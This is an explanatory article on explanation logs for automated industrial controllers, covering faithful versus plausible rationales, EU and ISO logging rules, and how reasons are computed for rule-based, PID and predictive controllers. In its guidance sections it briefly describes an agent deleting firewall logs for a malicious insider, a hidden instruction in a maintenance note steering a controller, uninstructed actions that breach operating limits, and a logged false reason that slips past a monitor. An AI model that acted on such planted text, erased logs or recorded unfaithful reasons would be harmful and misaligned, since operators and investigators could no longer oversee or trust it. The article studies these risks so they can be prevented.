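# Explanation logs and after-the-fact justifications in autonomous industrial control

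## What does an industrial control system record, and what counts as a reason?

An explanation log records each action an automated controller takes, along with a reason for it. Refineries, power grids and water works have long recorded which valve moved, at what second, and on whose command. The reasons were in design documents, in the controller's program, or in the memory of the operator on duty. That works well enough while controllers follow fixed rules that somebody can look up, but less well once a trained model picks the settings, and some systems now record a reason along with the action.

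Some of these reasons are computed by a defined procedure from the controller's own rules, equations or model. Others are written rationales, which are free text from a person or a language model. The two can look identical on a control-room screen, but someone reading one after an accident needs to know whether it reports what made the controller act or only sounds plausible.

### Loops, layers and interlocks

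The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes a loop as having a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. The controller computes a command from the measurement and a set point, the target value it has to hold. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

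The controller is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, computes its outputs and writes them. A supervisory system above the local controllers collects measurements, shows them to operators and sends set points down. At a single site such as a refinery, this system is usually called a distributed control system. When the equipment is spread along a pipeline or across a grid, engineers call it SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition.

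Control loops can be nested, with one loop supplying the set point for another. Suppose a supervisory controller lowers the set point for a flow, and a local controller closes the valve a little in response. It is correct but nearly useless to explain that the valve moved because the set point fell, since anyone asking wants to know why the supervisory controller lowered it.

Plants also have interlocks, fixed logic that blocks or forces an action for safety regardless of the controller's command. The best known are safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves, and bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that engineers often keep these systems independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure there does not disable the protection. The reason for an interlock's action is usually easy to find, because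 it depends on whether a reading crossed a threshold.

### An invented reactor

The reason for an action is harder to identify when a controller weighs several measurements. In a hypothetical example, a reaction in a chemical reactor gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. At 03:14:07 a controller cuts the set point for the reactor's feed from 12.0 to 10.5 cubic metres per hour (m³/h). The log entry contains the text "reactor temperature rising". The historian, the plant's database of time-stamped measurements and commands, shows that the temperature rose from 81.8 to 82.0 °C and the cooling-water flow fell from 40 to 30 m³/h.

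The logged text is accurate, since the temperature did rise. But this reactor's normal band is 81.5 to 82.5 °C, and the rise of 0.2 degrees only brought the temperature to 82.0, the middle of that band. It would be very odd for a controller to cut the feed by an eighth in response to that. Meanwhile, the reactor had lost a quarter of its cooling water, which looks like a much better reason to cut the feed.

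A better reason may not be the actual reason. The controller may have cut the feed because of the cooling-water reading, the temperature trend, both, or something else. A reactor with less cooling gets warmer, so the temperature rise may be only a side effect of the lost cooling water. In that case, the historian would have recorded the rise just before the feed cut even if the controller had no temperature input.

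### The records a plant already keeps

Most plants keep several records that bear on such an event, some of them because the law or an industry standard requires it.

| Record | What it holds | What a reader can learn | Is there a "why"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | Time-stamped measurements and commands | What, when | No |
| Event log | Alarms, state changes and commands in order of time | What, when, which person or device | Sometimes, as a short message |
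| Sequence-of-events recorder | Changes of state in switches, breakers and trips, often to the millisecond | What happened first | No |
| Operator's shift log | Free text for the next shift | What the operator noticed and did | Yes, in the operator's words |
| Change records | Edits to control logic, limits and alarm thresholds | What changed, when, who asked, who approved | Yes, for the rule |

The historian also has gaps, which can make it hard to establish causes. In one of NIST's example layouts, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or every 60 seconds. With one value a minute, the historian can't show whether the cooling water fell just before 03:14:07 or just after, so it can't establish whether the fall came early enough to be a cause. Many historians also store a new value only when the measurement has moved by more than a set amount. With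 a threshold of 0.5 °C, the rise from 81.8 to 82.0 would never reach the database, and a true log entry reporting it would look false.

Sequence-of-events recorders exist because dozens of breakers and relays can change state within a second when a power station trips, and engineers want to know which went first. The recorders only register things that switch, so they would show a cooling-water pump tripping but not a filter slowly clogging.

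An event log normally identifies who acted by an operator's login or a device's name. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, recommend in guidance written with seven partner bodies that plants log AI decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary machine or user. Their sample audit trail, for a model that predicts maintenance needs, consists of operating data such as timestamps, inputs and outputs, which show what happened and when. The agencies also tell operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reached its outputs, and they call it an open question whether current explanation tools would be adequate for industrial plants.

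In conventional systems, an engineer writes the message text when configuring the alarm or rule, possibly years before it first appears on a screen. If three conditions can trigger the same feed cut and share the message "reactor temperature rising", the entry will show that message whichever condition fired. That alone could explain the entry at 03:14:07, without anyone having made anything up.

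The shift log is the only routine record in which a person writes down why things happened that night, and entries may be rushed because they are written at the end of a shift. Change records contain reasons too, often good ones that a second engineer has reviewed, but for rules rather than events. A change record may explain why the reactor has a rule for cutting feed when cooling runs low, but it can't show that the rule fired at 03:14:07. It also can't show that the approved rule was the one running, since instructions and alarm thresholds can be changed without authorisation, which NIST warns plants about.

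### Cause, goal and grounds

The question "Why did the controller cut the feed?" has at least three kinds of answer, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

One answer gives the *cause*, which is whatever in the controller's inputs, logic and internal state produced the command. A cause is naturally understood counterfactually. For example, the cooling-water reading was part of the cause if the set point would not have dropped to 10.5 had the reading stayed at 40 m³/h and everything else been the same.

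The reading counts as the reason for the cut, even if it is wrong. A faulty flow meter that showed 30 m³/h while 40 m³/h of water ran through the pipe would produce the same cut. An accident investigator will ask why the flow fell or why the meter failed, but those questions are about what caused the situation, and the controller's log can be complete without recording the answers.

A cut can also have more than one cause. If the rule requires both low cooling and a rising temperature, removing either one would have prevented the cut, so "reactor temperature rising" is only half of the cause. If either condition alone is enough and both held, removing only one would not have prevented the cut, and an investigator who tests them only one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

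Another answer is the *goal* of the action, which here was presumably to keep the reactor from overheating. Goals come from the designers, and in a controller that learned by trial and error they take the form of a score it learned to maximise. A goal is informative, but it explains rather little about a particular action. The controller had the same goal at 03:13, when it left the feed alone, and opening the cooling-water valve would have served that goal just as well.

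A third answer gives the *grounds*, the facts and norms that make the action acceptable. Less cooling water removes less heat, a smaller feed produces less heat, and we can suppose that the operating procedure allows a feed of 10.5 m³/h. These grounds would be equally good if the controller had used none of them and had cut the feed at random, happening to do so at the right moment.

Which answer people need depends on what they are doing. An operator deciding at 03:15 whether to let the cut stand mostly needs grounds. An investigator needs the cause, and so does anyone who wants to predict what the controller will do next time, because the same cause will produce the same action even when the grounds are missing. The sentence "Feed reduced to keep the reactor within safe limits, in line with operating procedure" reads well, but it gives only a goal and some grounds, not a cause.

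### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the action. It is *plausible* if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the reactor's controller acted on the cooling-water reading alone. The entry "cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h" is then faithful, and most engineers would also find it plausible. "Reactor temperature rising" is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose instead that a trained controller had learned from an accidental regularity to cut the feed whenever the power draw of an unrelated pump dips. An entry reporting this would be faithful, but the operator who read it would think something was broken, and would be right, because the controller itself would be faulty. A system that learned to write only plausible entries would hide such faults, which an explanation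 log ought to expose.

Whether a logged reason is true is a separate question from whether it affected the action. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI can hallucinate, fabricating a plausible but false response. People can catch this kind of error in a log by checking existing records. If the entry had read "reactor temperature above 82.5 °C", anyone with access to the historian could have quickly refuted it. The actual entry, "reactor temperature rising", passes the same check. The historian shows that the temperature rose, but doesn't record whether the rise affected the action.

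It also matters when the rationale came into being, relative to the choice of action:

- *Before the choice.* A language-model controller, in which a large language model picks the commands, may write out a line of reasoning and then a command. The reasoning can influence the command that follows it. Whether it did in a given case is a further question.
- *With the choice.* A conventional program can issue the command and the message from the same branch of code. If no other branch issues that message, the message identifies the branch, and that is close to the best a log can offer.
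- *After the choice.* This is the after-the-fact justification. The operator's note at the end of the shift is one. So is the output of a narrator model, a language model that explains actions chosen by a different controller.

A justification written after an action cannot have caused it, but it may still be faithful. That depends on the author's access to the process that made the choice. An engineer who has the program and the stored inputs can work out a week later exactly why the feed dropped. A narrator model that receives only the historian's data has to guess, and in the reactor's case several guesses fit the data equally well. The log entry doesn't distinguish these cases, because its timestamp, 03:14:07, is the time of the command. The text may have been written at that moment, some seconds later, or on the day an engineer configured the message.

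### How far AI acts on plants today

AI directly controls some industrial processes, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sold or bought the systems. In the clearest case, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents now directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers trained them on a simulator of the plant and introduced them in three phases. The company initially reported 10 to 15 percent less use of amine and steam, around 5 percent less use of power, and far fewer manual interventions, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's safety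 and interlock functions stayed fully in place beneath the agents.

A petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi has gone less far toward autonomous control. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported in January that Borouge, which operates the complex, and the American supplier Honeywell had completed a proof of concept in a live plant, with results that "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency. By June Honeywell was describing the product, Experion Cognition, as a platform that both recommends and makes automated decisions. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the head of Honeywell's process business claims that it brings autonomous control rooms into production, but Borouge's more cautious statement that it still intends to assess where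 it could scale up the technology seems the safer guide.

At some other plants, AI recommends actions and operators decide whether to take them. The German chemical company Evonik runs models at Marl and Antwerp that draw on more than a million simulated operating scenarios and recommend efficient settings on a dashboard. Steam use in the first applications fell by about 6 percent. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* adds that the company is developing an automated transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove the operator's decision. When an operator accepts a recommendation, an explanation log has two reasons to record, the model's reason for recommending the setting and the operator's reason for accepting it, and these may differ. At Fadhili no operator makes that decision, so the log has only the system's reason to record.

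Honeywell also sells a purely advisory assistant that combines plant data with language models. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* reports that the assistant predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead in pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies.

Nobody seems able to say precisely how common each arrangement is. A roundtable reported in *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), from IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, found AI with executive control "much less common" than AI for design and monitoring. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, still place most industrial deployments of AI agents in the earliest phase, where the agent monitors and flags and a person decides. This is the opinion of two engineers at a systems integrator,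 but the individual cases fit it. The British safety regulator has the largest collection of examples. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, with separate categories for decision support and autonomous control. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous survey circulated mainly on LinkedIn in late 2024, and the rest came from the regulator's own staff. Such a sample shows the range of uses well but is a poor basis for estimating how common each one is.

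The evidence so far suggests that language models that choose commands themselves are used mostly in the laboratory. In a Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) built prototypes in which such models plan and control production tasks. Xia reports that the models issued correct commands at a high rate but still needed human intervention in safety-critical conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

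## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

A plant can comply with most of the rules on AI records without recording why its controllers act as they do. Lawmakers and standards bodies have mainly asked for records of events, inputs and software versions, so that an authority can later check whether the approved product was running within its approved limits. The guidance that comes closest to covering reasons, such as why a reactor's feed fell at 03:14:07, is mostly voluntary.

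### Two EU regulations

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the record-keeping rule in *Article 12*. That rule now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Kept for | For whom | Is a reason required? |
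|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 (tracing log) | Manufacturer | Log of interventions and of uploaded safety software versions | Five years after each upload | National authority, on a reasoned request | No |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 (self-evolving systems) | Manufacturer | Data on safety-related decision-making | One year after collection | National authority, on a reasoned request | Unclear |
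| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6(g) | Manufacturer | A message about what the machine will do and why | No storage duty | Operator | Yes, where relevant |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Provider, deployer and authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision about a person | No storage duty | The affected person | Yes, but critical infrastructure is exempt |

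The Machinery Regulation mainly covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, such as a feed pump, and groups of machines that work as one. It excludes transformers and high-voltage switchgear, so it doesn't cover a good part of the electricity grid. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a plant that assembles its own production line can't leave the logging to a supplier.

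Unlike change records, the five-year tracing log shows which version of the safety software somebody actually uploaded. If a contractor had altered the reactor's safety software a month before the feed cut, the authority would find the upload in the log, but the log wouldn't explain why the software acted as it did.

The one-year duty seems more promising. It applies to control systems whose behaviour or logic evolves by itself, which in practice appears to mean machine learning, and it covers data on the "decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function. But such data are not defined in any of the regulation's 38 definitions. A manufacturer could store only the input readings and output commands and argue that this is enough. An authority could reply that the data must also show how the software got from one to the other.

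The limit to safety functions matters at least as much, because engineers have been most reluctant to use AI for those functions. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The reactor's interlock clearly performs one. The controller that trimmed the feed while the temperature was still normal probably doesn't, or at least its manufacturer could reasonably argue that it doesn't. At the Fadhili gas plant, the ordinary safety and interlock functions stayed in place beneath the learning agents. A plant built this way may have no learned safety function, in which case this clause wouldn't require its manufacturer to record anything.

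Point 1.1.6(g) requires manufacturers, where relevant, to design machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including what they are going to do and why. The drafters presumably had in mind something like an arm that displays "moving left to clear the conveyor". This rule is about working safely beside a machine and doesn't oblige anyone to store the message, so an investigator who arrives a week later may find no record of the reason the machine gave.

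### What the AI Act adds

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to one of three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For a plant's controller, the provider would typically be the company that sells it under its own name, and the deployer would be the plant.

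The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show each period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For an industrial controller, the provider determines which events are relevant. The cooling-water reading would be an obvious choice, but the article does not require any specific measurement.

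Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the reactor's controller writes its logs to the plant's own servers, the plant must keep them. Six months is short for process equipment, because a vessel can crack years after the temperature swings that weakened it.

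Only some AI systems in industrial plants are high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. AI in a waterworks may therefore be covered, but chemical reactors aren't listed. A reactor's controller could still be high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 counted machinery among those products. Annex I was amended in 2026, and the amended version determines whether the Act's logging rules now apply directly to a machine.

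Under Article 86 of the Act, a person who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision based on a high-risk system has a right to ask the deployer for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, the category that includes grids and waterworks. The exception is understandable, since a valve movement is not usually a decision about a particular person, but it means that the article most directly concerned with the reasons for decisions doesn't apply to the controllers discussed here.

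### Draft standards

Companies will probably comply with the AI Act mostly by following standards. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The wording a technical committee chooses for a standard can therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12.

The main candidate is the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards body. Its first part, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging. CEN sent that draft out for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish it in May 2027. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed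 within its intended purpose.

That is a test of conformity, and a system can pass it without anyone knowing what caused its decisions. Suppose the reactor's log shows that the approved version of the controller was running, that it received readings of 82.0 °C and 30 m³/h, and that the new set point of 10.5 m³/h was within the permitted range. An authority could verify everything the definition mentions and still not know whether the controller had responded to the temperature, the cooling water or neither.

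The draft's general list of loggable events covers changes in sensor readings, such as a temperature in degrees Celsius, and changes in the AI's performance and accuracy, in security status, and in the quality and storage of data. The list is open-ended, but none of its items is a reason for the AI's actions. The draft is still written with investigations in mind, since it notes that events can form causal chains and counts the absence of an expected change as an event. The log could therefore also record that a cooling-water valve should have opened at 03:14 but stayed shut.

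CEN's approach to log retention is better than a flat six months. Where a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm. That would work for a vessel that cracks years later. Harm here means injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can result in one of those, so a ruined batch wouldn't qualify.

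CEN's draft relies on a more general one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which is the draft international standard 24970 on AI system logging. National standards bodies finished voting on it in February 2026, and it was still unpublished when CEN circulated its own text in May. Its description of what logs can include has two items that look like places to record a reason. "Decisions" means the choice itself, such as triggering an alert. "Annotations" are notes that a person or a program adds to describe behaviour, flag anomalies or provide "interpretive context". The text "reactor temperature rising" would count as an annotation, and so would a paragraph that a narrator model wrote an hour later.

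Where applicable, the ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the precision of the timestamps and the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log. A supplier that stores the cooling flow only once a minute would have to justify that choice in writing. This requirement seems sensible, particularly as the draft acknowledges in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

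### Government guidance

The principles that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025 are voluntary, but unlike the texts above, they deal specifically with AI in plants. The agencies advise operators to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and to configure the logs so that AI decisions can be used in compliance checks and forensic analysis. They note that most international AI standards are written for office-type computing, and that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce but may still be legally required.

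The agencies are much more tentative about reasons. They distinguish transparency, which concerns how an AI system works as a whole, from explainability, which concerns why it made a specific decision. They recommend that operators explore interpretable models and explanation tools "where possible", and could hardly have recommended more given their doubts about such tools.

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems in which a model, usually a language model, plans and acts through software tools. The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out controlling the reactor. Where it is used, they say developers should log material that documents the agent's actions and decision-making process, and operators should monitor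 its prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions.

The agencies see several obstacles to this. The same prompt can produce different actions each time, so rerunning it may not reproduce an event. When several agents share a task, fragmented logs may make it hard to tell which one made a mistake. Long chains of reasoning also produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

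They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete log entries before it is carried out. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has the permissions.

Another recommendation is to flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. This would catch a language-model controller that writes that it will hold the feed at 12.0 m³/h and then cuts it to 10.5. It would miss a controller that writes "cutting feed to 10.5 because the temperature is rising" and makes that cut, but in response to the cooling water. The monitor would not flag this because the stated intention matches the behaviour, and the false reason would go into the log.

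The newest American text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. Most plants are outside that audience for now. However, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, lists unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators among the agencies' examples of an incident, so a language model that moves a valve on its own initiative would be the kind of event they mean.

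According to the same summary, organisations should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). They should also preserve the model's weights and any rejected actions, as far as the investigation needs them. People should then verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one that caused the incident should cross-check them. The cross-check is a sensible precaution if the agent's own account is part of the evidence. The lawyers predict that courts and insurers will treat these practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, but this is not yet law.

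An investigator needs to know an event's cause to classify it under these practices. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. For example, a language-model controller might shut off the reactor's feed entirely, against its operating limits. This is an ordinary cyber attack if the controller did so because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a maintenance note, and a control incident if no one had directed it. The historian would show the same flow curve in both cases. The classification depends on what the model had read and whether that caused it to shut off the feed.

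More American guidance is on the way. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice that followed a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of an AI system's reasoning that ordinary security monitoring misses. According to MeriTalk, the work could also lead to an update of NIST's log-management guide to cover forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle.

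### Written reasons in medicine manufacturing

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules covers computerised systems used by drug manufacturers. Under its 2011 version, manufacturers should document the reason whenever someone changes or deletes GMP-relevant data. They should also review their audit trails regularly and be able to produce them in a generally intelligible form.

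If the reactor made a drug ingredient, a technician who corrected a stored temperature from 82.0 to 81.8 °C would have to give a reason. This rule doesn't seem to cover the controller's 1.5 m³/h cut in the feed, which is an action in the process and not a correction to a record, so the cut could go unexplained.

The rule doesn't require proof that the stated reason was the technician's real one. "Typing error" may be true, or it may hide a reading that somebody didn't like. The entry still has some value because a reviewer can question the technician, compare the entry with the instrument's own record, and notice if the same person reports typing errors unusually often. The technician could also lose their job over a false entry, whereas a language model that fills in the same field has no such stake, and questioning it afterwards may only produce more text of the same kind.

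### Must a recorded reason be faithful?

None of the provisions described here expressly requires that the reason recorded for an action be what actually produced it. A few come close enough that an auditor could try to argue they do.

The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to generate logs that accurately represent the events they record. The entry "Reactor temperature rising" meets this requirement if the event is the temperature rise. But an auditor could argue that the controller's decision is also an event, and that an entry is inaccurate if it misstates how the controller reached that decision. This argument seems sound, but the auditor would still need a way to show that the entry was wrong.

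The Machinery Regulation's one-year duty is a better basis for requiring faithful explanations. Manufacturers must enable the recording of data on the decision-making process, and a rationale that describes some other process arguably isn't such data. On that reading, an unfaithful explanation wouldn't fulfil the duty, however convincing it was. But the duty covers only self-evolving systems that perform safety functions, and no authority can apply it before January 2027.

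The lack of a faithfulness requirement may be partly deliberate, or at least prudent, because regulators can't easily enforce a standard that nobody knows how to measure. A law that demanded a reason for every action, with no way of checking it, would mostly create demand for narrator models, which can produce a reason for any action. For now, requirements to keep inputs, outputs and software versions are probably more useful to investigators, who can use those records to check a reason offered later.

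## How can reasons be computed from the controller itself?

The type of controller determines how precisely an engineer can work out its reason from its program and inputs. With a fixed rule, finding the reason takes almost no extra work. With a neural network, the engineer can at best estimate the reason, and the estimate can change with the choices the engineer makes in computing it. Any of the controllers below could have cut the reactor's feed from 12.0 to 10.5 m³/h at 03:14:07, but the reason would differ for each.

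### Rules and interlocks

Suppose the reactor's controller contains the rule "if the cooling-water flow is below 32 m³/h, set the feed to 10.5". When the rule fires, the program can log the rule's number and version and the reading that triggered it, for example "Rule 17, version 4: cooling-water flow 30 m³/h, limit 32". The same branch of code should issue the command and write the log entry. If a rule has several conditions, the program should log the state of each one, so a reader can see whether one alone would have triggered the rule.

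For interlocks, engineers also store the first condition to trip, called the first-out, because a shutdown creates abnormal readings of its own. Suppose an interlock stops the feed if the cooling pump stops, if the cooling-water flow drops below 15 m³/h, or if the temperature exceeds 90 °C. When the pump stops, the flow drops below its limit a few seconds later, and the temperature may exceed its limit some minutes after that. An operator who then looks at the screen sees three alarms, any of which could have stopped the feed. If two conditions trip within one PLC cycle, though, the program can't determine which came first, so it's better to log both than to log whichever one the program happens to check first.

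Such a trace shows that Rule 17 fired, but not why anyone wrote it. Builders of expert systems, programs that reason with hundreds of hand-written rules, ran into this problem in the 1970s. The best-known case is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections and could display the rules behind its advice. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, examined why those displays explained so little to people who didn't already know the medicine. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling for a long time over one simple rule about young children and the antibiotic tetracycline. The rule is obvious to a doctor who knows that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but it doesn't mention teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that combines two antibiotics without mentioning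 that they reinforce each other. They attribute such gaps to efficiency, since the program didn't need the missing facts to reach its conclusion.

Swartout (1981) observed in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* that translating a program's code or trace into English can show a user what the program did, but not why that was reasonable, unless a programmer has written the justification in advance. As a remedy, Swartout (1983) proposed in *XPLAIN* recording the decisions made in developing the program and drawing the justifications from that record.

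Most plants already have something similar in their change records. If the entry for Rule 17 includes the number of the change record that introduced the rule, a reader can go straight from the cause of the feed cut to the rationale for the rule. The rationale may still be wrong. Clancey writes that in the 1970s the MYCIN team regarded such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct, and that people would now call them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule but don't prove the rule right.

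### Why this and not that?

Operators often want to know why a controller did one thing instead of another. An operator who sees the feed drop, for example, may think the controller should have opened the cooling valve.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are well suited to such questions because their programmers write down goals, the alternative plans for reaching each goal, and the conditions under which each plan is available. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a procedure for answering "why did you do X instead of F?" from this tree of goals and plans. The procedure first collects everything that explains X: the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out alternatives, and preferences among the alternatives that remained. It then removes whatever applies equally to F.

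If such an agent ran the reactor, it could protect it by shutting it down or by keeping it running with different settings. To keep it running, the agent could open the cooling valve further or cut the feed. If it cut the feed, the full explanation would be that the valve was already fully open, the feed was above its permitted minimum, and the agent prefers running the reactor to shutting it down. If the operator asked why it cut the feed instead of opening the valve, the answer would leave out that preference, because both options keep the reactor running. The answer would then be mostly that the valve was already fully open, which is probably what the operator wanted to know.

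The beliefs in such an explanation are the same data the agent used to choose its plan, but the preferences are more doubtful. In the basic version of Winikoff's procedure, if two plans were available and the agent took one, the explanation includes a preference for that plan. An agent that took the first available plan in its file would get the same explanation, even though it had no preference. Winikoff notes that programmers can make these explanations more precise by adding explicit values to the tree, which seems well worth doing for an industrial log.

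Winikoff tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The median contrastive explanation hardly grew once full explanations had more than ten elements. In an online experiment with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, which yielded 104 usable responses, participants trusted the systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. The participants were members of the public, so plant operators may react differently.

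### PID control

Many local controllers have no rules or plans to log. A PID controller computes its output u from the error e, which is the set point minus the measurement:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The proportional term, Kp·e, depends on the current error. The integral term depends on the error accumulated over time, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. The term u₀ is the output at the start of the period.

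Suppose a PID controller adjusts the reactor's feed once a minute to hold the temperature at 81.8 °C. All three gains are 3, with time in minutes, temperature in °C and feed in m³/h. At 03:13:07 the temperature is on target and the feed is 12.0. A minute later the temperature is 82.0, so the error is −0.2.

- The proportional term is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6.
- The temperature rose steadily, so the error averaged −0.1 over the minute, and the integral term is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3.
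- The error changed by −0.2 in one minute, so the derivative term is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6.

The terms add up to −1.5, which lowers the feed to 10.5 m³/h. An engineer would call this tuning aggressive, but the terms account for the change exactly. They also show that "reactor temperature rising" is a faithful entry. The loss of cooling water may explain why the temperature rose, but this controller has no flow reading, so it could not have responded to the loss directly.

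Two complications come up in practice. The integral term depends on past errors, and after months of operation part of its value may come from a disturbance that nobody remembers. An engineer can't reproduce the split between the terms without the stored value of the integral. Controllers also clip their output to the range of the valve or pump. If the formula yields a feed of −2 and the controller sends 0, the three terms no longer add up to the command, so the log needs to record the limit.

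### Predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond to possible moves. It picks the sequence of moves that gives the best predicted result without breaking any limits, carries out the first move, takes new measurements and starts again. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) describes the two-stage version that is widespread in refineries and petrochemical plants. The first stage uses a linear program (LP), an optimisation in which the objective and all limits are linear, to calculate the most profitable steady targets. The second stage moves the plant towards them. The paper reports that plant staff often have to go through large static tables to answer questions like "why is the LP cutting feed rate?", and that operators who don't get a satisfactory answer may switch off the entire controller.

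For the reactor, the linear program could be as small as this:

maximise f, subject to f ≤ 12 and f ≤ 0.35w

Here f is the feed flow and w is the cooling-water flow, both in m³/h. We can take the limit of 12 as the feed pump's capacity. The other limit is a heat balance in which each cubic metre of cooling water removes the heat from 0.35 cubic metres of feed.

With w at 40, the heat balance allows a feed of 14, so the pump limit holds the feed at 12.0. Engineers call a limit an active constraint when the solution sits exactly on it. When w falls to 30, the heat balance allows only 0.35 × 30 = 10.5, so it becomes the active constraint and the feed drops to 10.5. A faithful log entry for this controller would be "feed limited by cooling water, 30 m³/h". The entry "reactor temperature rising" would be unfaithful because the temperature doesn't appear in the problem.

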